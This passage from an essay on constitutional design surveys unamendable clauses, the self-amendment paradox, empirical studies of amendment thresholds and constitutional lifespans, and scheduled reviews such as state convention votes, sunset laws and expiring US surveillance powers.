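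Albert usually opposes unamendability because it stops citizens from deciding what their constitution should stand for. He would instead set several levels of difficulty, much like the tiered amendment rules described earlier, so that even the most protected provision could be changed. *America's Amoral Constitution* (Albert 2021) describes the US Constitution as neutral about outcomes, requiring only that a change follow the right procedure, and concludes that "no rule is unamendable". Albert calls this both the source of the Constitution's popular legitimacy and the greatest threat to its liberal democratic principles. Roznai notes that Albert has made one exception, arguing that the Constitution can stay coherent only if the democratic rights in the First Amendment count as informally unamendable. Schwartzberg allows a similar exception, so two of the strongest critics of entrenchment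 would still give special protection to the rights people need for political argument.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

Any protection for a constitution's core depends on the amendment rule, so it matters whether people can use that rule to change itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that, strictly speaking, they cannot. Suppose clause A makes an amendment valid if, and only if, three quarters of the states agree. By that majority, the states replace it with clause B, which requires only two thirds. Ross treats this as a deduction:

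1. Clause A is the test of a valid amendment.
2. Clause B passed that test.
3. Therefore clause B is now the test of a valid amendment.

A later amendment supported by 70 percent of the states would be invalid under A but valid under B. The conclusion of the deduction contradicts its first premise, so Ross thinks B cannot get its authority from A.

Countries do amend their amendment rules, as El Salvador did in 2025. Ross explained this in a 1969 article in the journal *Mind* by arguing that lawyers silently assume a higher rule. Under that rule, people must obey the authority that clause A sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody can amend this higher rule, because every change of authority relies on it. The philosopher Peter Suber calls it an "invisible, immutable amendment clause" in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). On Ross's view,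 even a constitution without an eternity clause has one unamendable rule, but that rule doesn't protect elections or rights, since an assembly could lawfully name a dictator as its successor.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of Ross's argument in a 1964 essay. He saw no contradiction because the two procedures govern different periods. Clause A applies until it is used to adopt a replacement, and clause B applies from then on. The amendment with 70 percent support fails if the states vote on it before the change and passes if they vote afterwards. This reading makes the rule of succession part of clause A, so no higher, unwritten rule is needed.

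Suber thinks Ross went wrong earlier, by assuming that a law's authority depends on a valid deduction. He draws on Hart's broader theory that a legal system's ultimate rules exist because officials and citizens accept them. If judges, legislators and the public treat clause B as the amendment rule, then it is the amendment rule, even if it cannot be derived from A. The delegates in Philadelphia benefited from this kind of acceptance after they ignored the Articles of Confederation. Logic therefore will not stop a government from loosening its own amendment rule. An eternity clause, too, binds only while the people who would have to enforce it accept it as binding.

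Suber invented a game, Nomic, to show how self-amendment works. Players take turns proposing changes to the rules, including the rules on how to change rules. Some rules start as "immutable", but the players can make one mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. Under another starting rule, changing the rules must never become completely impossible. The game thus starts with a protected core that players can lawfully open, and it gives special protection to their ability to make further changes.

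### Repealing the protection first

Constitutions often allow the same two moves by accident. Roznai (2014) notes that most unamendable provisions, including Article 79(3), do not protect themselves. Read literally, they have the same gap as New Zealand's section 268. Parliament can, for example, delete a ban on abolishing the republic and then abolish the republic.

Roznai rejects this manoeuvre as a fraud on the constitution. He would read every eternity clause as protecting itself from amendment, since otherwise it would be almost meaningless. But he also explains that even a removable clause would have some value, because legislators would have to repeal it openly, which invites public debate about the subject it protects, and some might hesitate to do so.

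Botelho (2019), in *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*, cites American scholars who call the two-step method a "sly scheme" and a "sleazy escape route". She finds it inelegant but worth defending. If lawyers forbid it to keep the amendment process pure, people who want to remove an outdated clause will have to break the constitution altogether, which is even less lawful and probably more dangerous.

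Her main example is Portugal, whose 1976 constitution followed a revolution against a right-wing dictatorship. It committed the country to a classless society and declared the revolution's nationalisations irreversible. Its long eternity clause protected elections, the right of opposition and the independence of the courts, as well as collective ownership of the means of production and central economic planning. Only five members of the assembly voted against the clause.

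By the late 1980s Portugal had joined the European Community, and its main parties no longer wanted a socialist economy. Amending the constitution required the votes of two thirds of the members of parliament, so in practice the two largest parties had to agree. In 1989 they rewrote the eternity clause and the economic provisions it protected. They replaced collective ownership with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership, and central planning with economic plans within a mixed economy. Nobody asked the Constitutional Court to review the change.

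Parliament changed the clause and the provisions it protected in a single revision rather than in two steps. Ordinary revisions in Portugal must be at least five years apart, unless four fifths of the members agree to an earlier one, and a parliament normally sits for four years. If the two steps had to take place in separate revisions, voters would usually elect a new parliament between them. The eternity clause would then work much like Sweden's requirement of two votes with an election in between, but with a higher threshold. Because parliament made both changes at once, there was no election between them, and the clause protected collective ownership no better than the ordinary two-thirds rule would have.

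### Protecting the means of correction

In 1989 Portugal's parliament dropped the protection of a disputed economic system but kept the protection of elections, opposition and free political expression. The reason to treat these differently is that voters can reverse a bad economic policy at the next election, but they can't reverse the loss of elections that way. Some majoritarians make an exception for elections for the same reason. A clause that protects the means of correcting mistakes rules out one kind of decision so that people can revise all the others. A clause that protects a substantive choice, such as an economic system, takes a question away from later majorities, who may understand it better than the drafters did.

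| Clause | What it made unamendable | Kind of protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina, 1669 | The whole constitution, including its nobility | Substantive choice | The owners revised it repeatedly |
| United States, 1787 | The slave trade until 1808 | Substantive choice | The protection expired and Congress banned the trade |
| Corwin amendment, 1861 | Slavery in the states | Substantive choice | Too few states ratified it |
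| Portugal, 1976 | Collective ownership and planning | Substantive choice | Parliament removed it in 1989 |
| Portugal, 1976 | Elections, opposition and free political expression | Means of correction | Still in force |
| Germany, 1949 | Democracy | Means of correction | Still in force |

These cases are few and well known, so they do not show that one kind of clause generally lasts longer. Portugal's parties may have kept the protection of elections because none wanted to abolish elections.

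Some provisions do not fit either category. The ban on torture follows from human dignity, but fair elections do not depend on it, since a country can hold them while its police torture prisoners. Condorcet's point about irreversible harm is a better argument for protecting the ban, because a later majority can repeal a law that permits torture but cannot undo what happened to the prisoners. The case for protecting federalism is more doubtful. Federalism lets opposition parties run regional governments and compete from there, but many democracies correct their mistakes without it.

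Substantive clauses can also damage the means of correction. When Turkey's courts ban a party in the name of territorial unity, its supporters can no longer vote for it. Turkey's constitution also forbids proposing amendments to its protected articles, and Botelho says that Portugal's clause likewise prevents democratic debate on its subjects through a proposed amendment. A ban on proposing amendments does more harm than a ban on passing them, because it stops a country from finding out through its own procedures how many people would now prefer something else.

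Clauses about elections can be mistaken too. Portugal's clause protects proportional representation as well as universal and secret voting, but a country might reasonably want to try another electoral system. Drafters could leave such details open to amendment by protecting only the general principle of free and fair elections. But judges would then have to decide what that principle requires, and the Indian court's ruling on judicial appointments shows how far judges can extend a general principle to protect their own powers.

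Drafters can reduce this danger by providing a lawful way around both parliament and the judges. Under Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law, the Basic Law ends on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. A parliamentary supermajority cannot abolish democracy by amendment, but the people can still lawfully replace the whole text, including a clause the court has misread. The article does not specify who may start the process or what majority it needs, and the Constitutional Court has left open whether the protected principles would bind a new constitution.

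## Do written thresholds decide how often constitutions change and how long they last?

Supporters of supermajorities and of ordinary majorities both assume that a higher threshold makes amendments rarer. Political scientists have tested this by comparing countries, and some found no effect. The better recent evidence suggests that a demanding rule does keep amendments rare, but an easy rule doesn't necessarily make them common.

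### Lutz's comparison of 82 constitutions

In 1994, the American political scientist Donald Lutz published an influential comparison of 82 constitutions, 50 from American states and 32 from countries. He gave each step of an amendment procedure points and added them up, so a parliamentary vote followed by a referendum scored higher than the vote alone. Constitutions with higher scores had fewer amendments. Longer constitutions had more amendments, presumably because they contain more provisions that can go out of date.

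Lutz ranked New Zealand's constitution as the easiest of the 32 to amend and the US Constitution as the hardest, ahead of Japan's, which has not been amended since it took effect in 1947. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that American states amend their constitutions, on average, five times as often as the country amends the federal one. National attitudes can't easily explain that gap, since the same people live under both. But state constitutions tend to be longer and contain more detailed policy, so easier amendment rules may account for only part of the gap.

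### Ginsburg and Melton on amendment culture

Two decades later, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argued instead, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that a country's amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They define amendment culture as people's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the proposal. They regard India, Brazil and Mexico as countries that amend readily, unlike the United States and Japan.

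They could find no international measure of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. Using data on up to 790 past and present constitutions, they tried to predict how often countries amended each one from the size of the required majority, the number of bodies that had to approve, the length of the text and several other features. George Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, quotes their finding that the institutional variables were "never statistically significant". Some relationships were even the opposite of what would be expected, with higher vote thresholds associated with more amendments. The amendment rate under the previous constitution was a much better predictor.

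Critics dispute this measure because a past amendment rate reflects more than attitudes. The United States scores zero for amendment culture because nobody managed to amend the Articles of Confederation. But every state could veto amendments to the Articles, so the zero reflects the amendment rule, which a measure of culture should exclude.

Many countries also keep their amendment rule when they replace their constitution. In an April 2025 book, Tsebelis compared current constitutions with the ones before them. Among countries that had stayed democratic throughout, the great majority had not changed how hard their constitution was to amend. If their amendment rate also stayed the same, the unchanged rule could be the reason.

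Including the past amendment rate in a statistical model can also hide the effect of rules. If past and present rates both depend on similar rules, the estimated effect of the past rate may include some of the effect of the rules. Tsebelis demonstrated this with invented data in which he set the true effects of three features of an amendment rule at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the effect of the past rate at 0.8. With 100 cases, the model estimated the effects of the three features at about −0.6, 0.1 and 0, none of them statistically significant, and the effect of the past rate at almost 1. So Ginsburg and Melton could have got their result even if rules mattered a good deal, though the simulation can't prove that this happened.

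Culture may still matter even if the past amendment rate measures it poorly. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, instead used surveys of people's values, covering up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found more amendments in individualistic societies and fewer where people dislike uncertainty. Once they took these values into account, the past amendment rate no longer had a significant effect. However, the original surveys questioned employees of IBM subsidiaries in the 1960s and 1970s, who may not have been typical of their countries. Tsebelis also doubts the reasoning, because individualists should presumably dislike paying taxes too, yet among 28 democracies the more individualistic ones collected more income tax.

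### Easy rules that countries rarely use

Tsebelis limits his own comparison to 94 democracies because written rules can't explain much where rulers ignore them. He adds up the share of the vote needed in each elected body and in any referendum. A parliament that can amend the constitution alone by simple majority scores 0.5, and a referendum adds another 0.5. Greece requires three fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in another, with an election between them, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A second chamber raises the score more if its party make-up differs from the first's. Germany requires two thirds in both chambers and scores 0.86 after an adjustment for this difference, slightly below the average of 0.88.

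Countries with higher scores amended their constitutions less often. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the score went with a decrease of 0.335 standard deviations in amendment frequency. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the score, the only explanatory variable in the calculation, accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in amendment frequency (0.335 squared). The rest must come from other causes or from measurement error.

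Tsebelis expects a loose relationship between how hard a constitution is to amend and how often it is amended. A demanding rule is enough to keep amendments rare, but countries with easy rules may have many amendments or few, because an easy rule doesn't make anybody use it. The data fit this pattern. For example, India and Spain both have fairly easy amendment rules on his index, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often.

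He also asked experts on each country to rate how important its amendments were, and the pattern was clearer when he left out the minor ones. This makes sense, because opponents may let a technical correction through but will use every vote to stop a change in the president's powers. The ratings are somewhat rough, though, since some countries had only one expert.

His index also reduces each constitution to a single number and ignores special procedures for particular provisions, so it can't be used to test whether the higher tiers in Canada or South Africa protect what they cover. The 2025 book extends the comparison to 103 democracies and finds the same general pattern.

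### Trust, activism and party control

If easy rules only make amendments possible, something else must explain why some countries amend their constitutions so often. A study in the *American Political Science Review* looks at one possible explanation, social capital, meaning people's trust and their participation in civic life. Amendments take bargaining and campaigning, which should both be easier where people trust politicians and are used to organising.

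The researchers first compared 57 democracies and found more amendments where people had more confidence in political institutions, and where more people signed petitions, joined boycotts or protested. Membership of voluntary groups made no clear difference. Countries with harder amendment rules still had fewer amendments. The researchers then followed about 80 democracies over time, which helps to rule out explanations based on lasting differences between countries. In all but two, South Korea and Denmark, amendments were more likely when civil society was more active.

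Tsebelis objects that the link between activism and amendments in the first comparison depends heavily on petitions, and that nobody has explained why signing them should lead to amendments. The link may sometimes be direct. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, so the amendment rule itself gives people a reason to sign. The researchers tested whether amendments increased later civic activity and found no sign that they did, but they used a different measure, so the result doesn't settle the question about petitions.

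Party control also affects how often constitutions change. Mussel, in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, argues that the number of veto players depends on both the voting rule and the party system, which helps explain why some countries with high thresholds amend their constitutions regularly. Under a two-thirds rule, a largest party with 45 percent of the seats needs votes from its rivals to pass an amendment, but an alliance with two-thirds of the seats can pass one alone, as in Hungary in 2010.

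The study of social capital offers some support for this. In 16 of the democracies it covers, its measure of amendment difficulty changed over time, mainly because parties' shares of legislative seats changed. Amendments became less likely as the two chambers grew further apart. The same written threshold can therefore be hard to meet after one election and easy to meet after the next.

### Why the results conflict

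Researchers don't agree on which constitutions are hard to amend. Astrid Lorenz ranked Belgium's as the most rigid of 39, with the Dutch constitution close behind. Tsebelis puts both among the easier ones to amend, with scores below 0.9. Arend Lijphart placed Germany's in his most rigid group, but it scores slightly below average on Tsebelis's index. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the existing indices, only three pairs correlated above 0.5, and one pair correlated negatively.

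Some of the disagreement comes from judgments about how to count. Counting the two Dutch votes (by simple majority, then by two thirds) the way Tsebelis counts the Greek ones would seem to give a score of at least 1.17, well above his upper limit of 0.9.

Indices also differ because drafters can make amendment hard in several ways and tend to substitute one for another. Mongolia requires three quarters of a single chamber, while Australia requires only simple majorities, but in both chambers and a referendum. An index based on majority size will rank Mongolia as harder to amend, while one that counts the bodies involved will rank Australia as harder. Tsebelis finds that 89 percent of countries that require only one body's approval set the threshold at two thirds or more, compared with 52 percent of those that require three. A researcher who looks only at majority size may therefore find no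 effect, because countries with low thresholds often make amendment difficult in another way.

Countries also choose their own amendment rules, which makes it hard to tell what effect the rules have. Parties that expect to agree can accept a high threshold and then meet it often, while parties that expect to quarrel may keep the threshold low so that they can still get something done. Comparing two such countries could suggest that high thresholds lead to more amendments, even if raising the threshold in either country would lead to fewer. Comparisons can also overstate how much strict rules prevent amendments. Groups that distrust one another may insist on vetoes and then agree on very little, so the vetoes appear to cause a deadlock that distrust would have caused anyway.

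Finally, the most demanding rules produce the least evidence. Suppose one rule leads to an amendment every 25 years on average and another to one every 50 years, with amendments arriving at random. The chance of seeing no amendment over twenty years is 45 percent under the easier rule and 67 percent under the harder one. A researcher could therefore infer little about which rule a country has from twenty years without an amendment, and many constitutions don't last that long.

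### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutions of independent states, except Britain, from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force. Countries had replaced 518 and formally suspended the other 82. They estimated that more than half end before age 20. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives an average lifespan of about 19 years and finds that constitutions last longer in democracies.

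This matches the term Jefferson proposed only by coincidence. He calculated his figure from mortality tables, whereas Elkins and colleagues measured how long countries kept their constitutions. Those constitutions did not usually end because a new generation had reviewed them. About half of the replacements took effect within three years of a marked shift towards or away from democracy. Others changed little about who held power. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, more than any other country, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian over that period.

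Elkins and colleagues' theory of why constitutions end starts with a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as serve another term. She may give up the idea if she expects courts, rivals or voters to resist. If she goes ahead, she can amend the constitution, seek a favourable interpretation of it, or suspend or replace it. The easier it is to amend, the less reason she has to get rid of the whole text. As the theory predicts, they found that constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer, but their 2009 book adds that extreme flexibility went with a higher risk of replacement.

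If this theory is right, some flexible constitutions survive because leaders can remove the limits they dislike. When a president abolishes her own term limit by amendment, the constitution stays in force and still counts as having survived. A long-lived constitution may therefore have stopped restraining the people in power, or made it harder for voters to replace them.

Some of the link between flexibility and survival may also come from how Elkins and colleagues define the end of a constitution. They count a change as an amendment if politicians follow the existing procedure and as a replacement if they don't. South Korea's governments have used the amendment procedure to overhaul the constitution so thoroughly that the country is now in its sixth republic. If a stricter rule had led them to make the same changes outside the procedure, the old constitution would have counted as replaced.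 Still, replacements usually change the text more than amendments do. Across 92 features of the texts, Elkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor.

Their statistical model can show whether flexible constitutions tended to last longer among countries that were similar in other measured ways, such as wealth and ethnic division. It can't show that loosening a particular country's amendment rule would make its constitution last longer, because trust between the parties may explain both why a constitution is easier to amend and why it lasts longer.

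Tsebelis raises further doubts about the 2009 finding. Its measure of flexibility draws on how often countries amended their constitutions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the written rule. Its data include dictatorships, where a constitution may have little influence. More flexibility also starts to shorten a constitution's life in the middle of the range, which is hard to reconcile with a warning about extreme flexibility. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, a review of the book and of Ginsburg and Melton's later article, also discusses Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin's criticism of the book's statistical method, and treats the idea of amendment culture as a response.

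Among constitutions more than a century old, Tsebelis lists six that are easy to amend, including those of Norway and New Zealand, and three that are hard to amend (those of the United States, Canada and Austria). He takes this only as a hint that flexibility helps constitutions last, because the list leaves out every constitution that failed.

### Change through courts and practice

Counts of amendments also leave out changes made without altering the constitution's text. The American legal scholar David Strauss argued in 2001 that formal amendments have mattered little in the United States since its early years, because the changes people wanted often came about in other ways. In 1924, Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it regulate child labour, but too few states ratified it. Congress restricted child labour by ordinary law in 1938, and three years later the Supreme Court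 upheld that law and overruled its 1918 decision against such a law. The Equal Rights Amendment also failed when its deadline passed in 1982, but the Court had already begun to strike down laws that treated men and women differently.

On this view, people who can't amend a constitution will look for another way to change it. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes three such routes in the United States. Judges reinterpret the text, Congress passes statutes so important that they work almost like constitutional provisions, and presidents change the practices that surround the text. Reliance on these routes may reinforce itself, because after decades without significant amendments people stop expecting change to come through amendment.

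There is some evidence for this substitution outside the United States. Judges who interpret a constitution have more freedom when politicians would struggle to overrule them by amendment. Tsebelis cites a study of Italy's Constitutional Court in 1956–1992, which found the court challenged laws more often when the parties needed for an amendment were further apart politically. Lijphart likewise found that countries with more rigid constitutions tend to have stronger judicial review, although drafters may choose both together.

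*The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* argues that even formal amendment in the United States has never depended only on the written procedure. According to the article, legally questionable amendments have been the norm, and following the rules exactly has not been the main factor in whether an amendment succeeds. If so, studies that score the text of Article V measure only part of what makes an American amendment possible.

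An institution that changes through its courts is not frozen, but it meets only in part the earlier test that its current and future members can still make the next change. Five of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can adopt a new reading of the Constitution, and five later justices can abandon it, as happened in 2022 when the Court withdrew the right to abortion it had recognised in 1973. Voters can influence this only by electing the presidents and senators who choose the justices, and the justices serve for life.

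If most Americans reject the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution and the Court won't change it, they usually need an amendment to overturn it. That amendment must meet the same thresholds that led people to seek change through the courts. Britain's Parliament can reverse a court's reading of a constitutional statute by an ordinary vote. So judges' mistakes are hardest for the public to correct in countries where the difficulty of amendment has left the most constitutional change to judges.

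*Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) notes that people also regard some major American statutes as almost impossible to amend, including the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Voting Rights Act. It argues for directing change towards routes that are easier to revise. Statutes are easier to revise in that Congress can replace them without asking the states, but they are also less secure. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a central part of the Voting Rights Act. The ruling left Congress free to write a new version, but Congress has not done so.

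Courts can also do little to change provisions with exact wording. Judges can find new meaning in "equal protection of the laws", but they can't read "two Senators from each State" as giving California a third. Many provisions that decide who holds power are this precise, including those on term lengths and how a bill becomes law. A country that relies on its courts for constitutional change may therefore keep its rights up to date for generations while the rules for choosing and replacing its government stay the same.

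## Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews lead to real revision?

A deadline can force a vote on provisions that courts can't reinterpret, such as the length of a president's term. American states, national parliaments and treaty conferences have tried both expiry dates and scheduled reviews, with very uneven results.

### Bargaining over tomorrow's fallback

A permanent law becomes the fallback in every later negotiation, because it continues if the parties can't agree on a change. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models how this affects bargaining. Two legislators choose between the same two policies every year, and last year's policy continues unless both vote to change it. One always leans further to the right than the other, but events such as recessions shift both legislators' preferences, so in many years they prefer the same policy.

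Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party each gain 2 from extra public spending in a recession year. In each of the four normal years that follow, the left gains 1 from the same spending and the right loses 1. If the spending is permanent, the right can't end it later without the left's consent. The right would gain 2 now and lose 4 afterwards, so it votes no, even though both parties want the money spent this year. If the spending lapses after one year, the right gains 2 and can refuse to renew it, so it votes yes.

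The general argument for temporary laws has four steps:

1. When laws are permanent, a vote to change one also changes the fallback for later years.
2. Each legislator therefore blocks some changes she would welcome today, in order to keep the fallback she will want when the two disagree.
3. When every law lapses to a fixed fallback, today's vote has no effect on later bargaining.
4. Each legislator then votes for what she wants now, and the two agree more often.

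Without expiry dates, each legislator's resistance to change strengthens the other's, because a legislator who expects the other to block changes expects the fallback to last longer and so has more reason to defend it. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, the legislators' preferences conflict in about a third of years, but they vote against each other in more than three quarters. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that even two legislators with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

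The problem disappears when a simple majority in a single chamber decides, because the legislator in the middle can always reverse a policy later. Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, find that it grows with how much consensus an institution requires and how volatile its conditions are. On this argument, the case for temporary laws is stronger in systems with more veto players. But the argument suits policies whose merits change from year to year, such as spending in a recession, and is a poor reason to let a guarantee of fair elections expire.

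Somebody also has to choose the fallback. The two legislators do better overall with a well-chosen fixed fallback, but each may prefer a different one, so Dziuda and Loeper expect that the legislators might fight over the expiry date itself. If recessions and booms keep recurring, the best fallback in a recession may also differ from the best one in a boom.

Today's policy often changes what people want later, contrary to another of the model's assumptions. Congress gave the American tax cuts of 2001 a ten-year limit, extended them once, and made most of them permanent in January 2013. By then, households had planned around the lower rates. If opponents of a temporary law foresee such a change, its expiry date gives them less reason to accept the law.

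### Asking voters whether to call a convention

The constitutions of fourteen American states require a vote at fixed intervals on whether to call a constitutional convention, a version of the plan Jefferson sent to Kercheval. According to Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention*, five states hold the vote every 10 years, Michigan every 16 and the other eight every 20. If voters say yes, they elect delegates, and normally they must also approve the delegates' proposals.

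Voters used to approve constitutional conventions fairly often. Benjamin reports in *The mandatory constitutional convention question referendum* that 72 automatic votes up to 1969 led to 20 conventions, and that 25 votes over the next three decades led to four. Rhode Island's 1984 vote was the last to produce a convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 convention votes between 1986 and 2022, most of them automatic. Rhode Island in 2024 and Michigan in 2026 bring the total to 38 votes without a convention.

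New Hampshire held eleven of the first 20 conventions. Until 1964 its constitution could be amended only by convention, so voters who wanted any change had to call one. *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions* (Dinan 2022) counts 250 state conventions from the 1770s onwards and attributes only 25 to scheduled referendums. Legislatures that called conventions themselves usually had a particular problem to solve, such as unequal electoral districts, public debt or the organisation of the courts. Conventions have thus depended more on whether people had a specific problem, and no easier way to fix it, than on scheduled votes.

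The last few conventions made real changes. Hawaii's voters called one in 1976, and the delegates created an office to manage resources for Native Hawaiians and limited governors to two consecutive terms. Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral* records that Rhode Island's convention sent 14 amendments to the voters in 1986. Voters approved eight, including one that established an ethics commission, and rejected an anti-abortion amendment.

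The main fear Dinan reports among voters is that a convention would open a "Pandora's box" of unexpected and controversial changes. In Rhode Island, voters could still reject the changes they disliked. But a convention can combine popular and unpopular changes in one package, and groups that benefit from an existing provision may not want any risk of losing it.

New York's 1997 vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention shows how hard it is to win approval even when many people want reform. The legislature had not passed a budget on time for thirteen years. A former governor had backed a convention, a commission had spent years preparing for one, and nearly every daily newspaper in the state supported it. Voters rejected the convention by 1,579,390 to 929,415, and another 1,693,788 left the question blank.

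Michigan voted on 3 November 2026 on whether to hold a constitutional convention of 148 elected delegates in 2027. With 16 percent of the votes counted, WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reported that 75.6 percent were against. State officials certified the election on 23 November, according to WKAR's *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout* (2026). Voters had also rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010. The question will return automatically in 2042, according to Citizens Research Council's *Michigan Constitutional Issues* (2026).

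These refusals don't show that the device is useless, since Michigan's voters had the regular opportunity that Jefferson wanted. State constitutions are also fairly easy to amend in other ways, so people who want to change one provision have little need for a convention. But a no vote is hard to interpret, because it may come from someone who likes the constitution or from someone who dislikes it but distrusts the delegates who would rewrite it.

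### When officials don't carry out the schedule

Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every twenty years on whether to call a constitutional convention, but the state has not held that vote since 1970. The legislature declined to put the question on the ballot in 1990. Four years later it asked voters to remove the requirement. They refused, but the legislature still did not put the convention question to them.

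Officials and litigants have also disputed what counts as a majority. More people voted for a convention than against one in Hawaii in 1996 and in Maryland in 2010, where the yes side won 54 percent. Neither state held a convention, because opponents argued that approval required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who left the question blank, and Hawaii's courts agreed.

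New York voters overwhelmingly approved a constitutional convention in 1886, but the governor and the legislature couldn't agree on how to choose the delegates, and it didn't meet until 1894. As a partial remedy, the delegates wrote into the constitution the number of delegates to future conventions, how they would be elected and when the first session would begin, so a later legislature could no longer stop a convention simply by failing to pass a law to organise it.

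Benjamin describes a subtler way to resist, in which legislators fail to fund preparatory work and then argue that an unprepared convention would be too risky. A schedule written into a constitution can't easily prevent this unless it also provides money and staff.

### Agencies that expire unless legislators renew them

State legislatures have been more willing to set deadlines for government agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, with support from the citizens' lobby Common Cause, and 35 other states followed within about five years. These laws set end dates for a list of agencies, often the boards that license barbers, estate agents and other trades. A legislative committee reviews each agency before its end date, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to renew it.

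About a third of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990, and Dziuda and Loeper counted 24 states with such laws in 2011. The reviews took up much staff time and seldom ended an agency of any size. Colorado's first round covered 13 agencies and cost more than $200,000. The legislature closed three of them, whose combined budgets were a small fraction of that cost.

Texas has kept one of the strongest systems. Most of its agencies come up for renewal every twelve years. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, which has its own staff, studies each agency. The legislature then considers a bill that usually renews the agency and changes how it works, often by giving it new powers, new duties or a different board. Since 1977 the state has ended about 40 agencies outright and about 50 more by moving their work elsewhere.

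The Texas commission estimates that its reviews since the early 1980s have produced about $1 billion in savings and extra revenue, many times what the reviews cost. This figure should be treated with caution because it adds up forecasts that analysts made at the time of each decision, not savings measured later. It also counts higher fees as gains, though the public pays them, and leaves out the time agencies spend preparing for review. Nor does it separate out changes the legislature would have made anyway. Even if the estimate is right, it comes to about $25 million a year over four decades, in a state that now spends more than $100 billion a year.

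Improved rules may be a better measure than savings, but they are harder to count. The expiry date helps improve rules because the legislature must pass a bill to keep the agency, and that bill can include the staff's proposals. The legislature could more easily ignore a report that recommended the same changes without a deadline.

Politicians can also use a renewal bill to bargain for something else. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was one of several agencies due to expire. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state senate, held up the bill to renew them because he wanted the house to restrict which bathrooms transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a renewal, and the governor had to call a special session, in which legislators renewed the agencies without passing the bathroom bill. Texas also gives an expired agency a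 year to shut down, so the medical board would not have closed immediately.

### Surveillance powers that Congress had to renew

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire in December 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then in 2006 made 14 permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two. One of those two, section 215, let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency (NSA) secretly relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

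Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew about the bulk collection. Supporters of temporary laws expect lawmakers to know more by the time of renewal, but secrecy kept most of the relevant evidence out of the debate. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 didn't authorise it.

The power was due to expire three weeks after that ruling. The Senate majority leader tried to extend it unchanged for two months and lost by 45 votes to 54. A House bill to end the bulk collection received 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June, and the Senate passed the House bill the next day by 67 votes to 32.

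If section 215 had been permanent, 41 senators could have blocked the reform and kept bulk collection going, at least until the courts stopped it. Because it was about to expire, they risked losing the whole power by blocking the reform. This is the clearest case of an expiry date changing the outcome, but the deadline alone wasn't enough, since earlier deadlines had led to no similar reform before the leak. Congress let section 215 lapse again in March 2020 and did not renew it, though investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier.

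Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and in doing so they also collect messages from Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) recounts that members of both parties pressed for stronger privacy protections each time. In 2024 a House proposal to require investigators to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress then renewed Section 702 with some smaller reforms, for only two years.

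When the dispute over warrants returned in 2026, Congress passed a series of short extensions. In June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, a similar attempt in the Senate failed, and Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June. *Key US surveillance law expires after Congress fails to agree on extension* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) attributes the final failure to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in intelligence, as acting head of the intelligence agencies, rather than to the warrant dispute. Trump named a different candidate after the votes, too late to prevent the lapse.

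Surveillance continued after the lapse because a court had approved the programme in March for up to a year, and the law allows collection until that approval ends. Companies that refuse to cooperate can be fined $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA chief lawyer, told KIOS that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for privacy reforms, also thought the danger was limited and wanted Congress to reform the law.

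The court's approval protects the country from the kind of gap Madison feared. It also weakens the deadline, because Congress can miss it without immediate consequences.

### A gun ban that lapsed and a mass expiry that ministers abandoned

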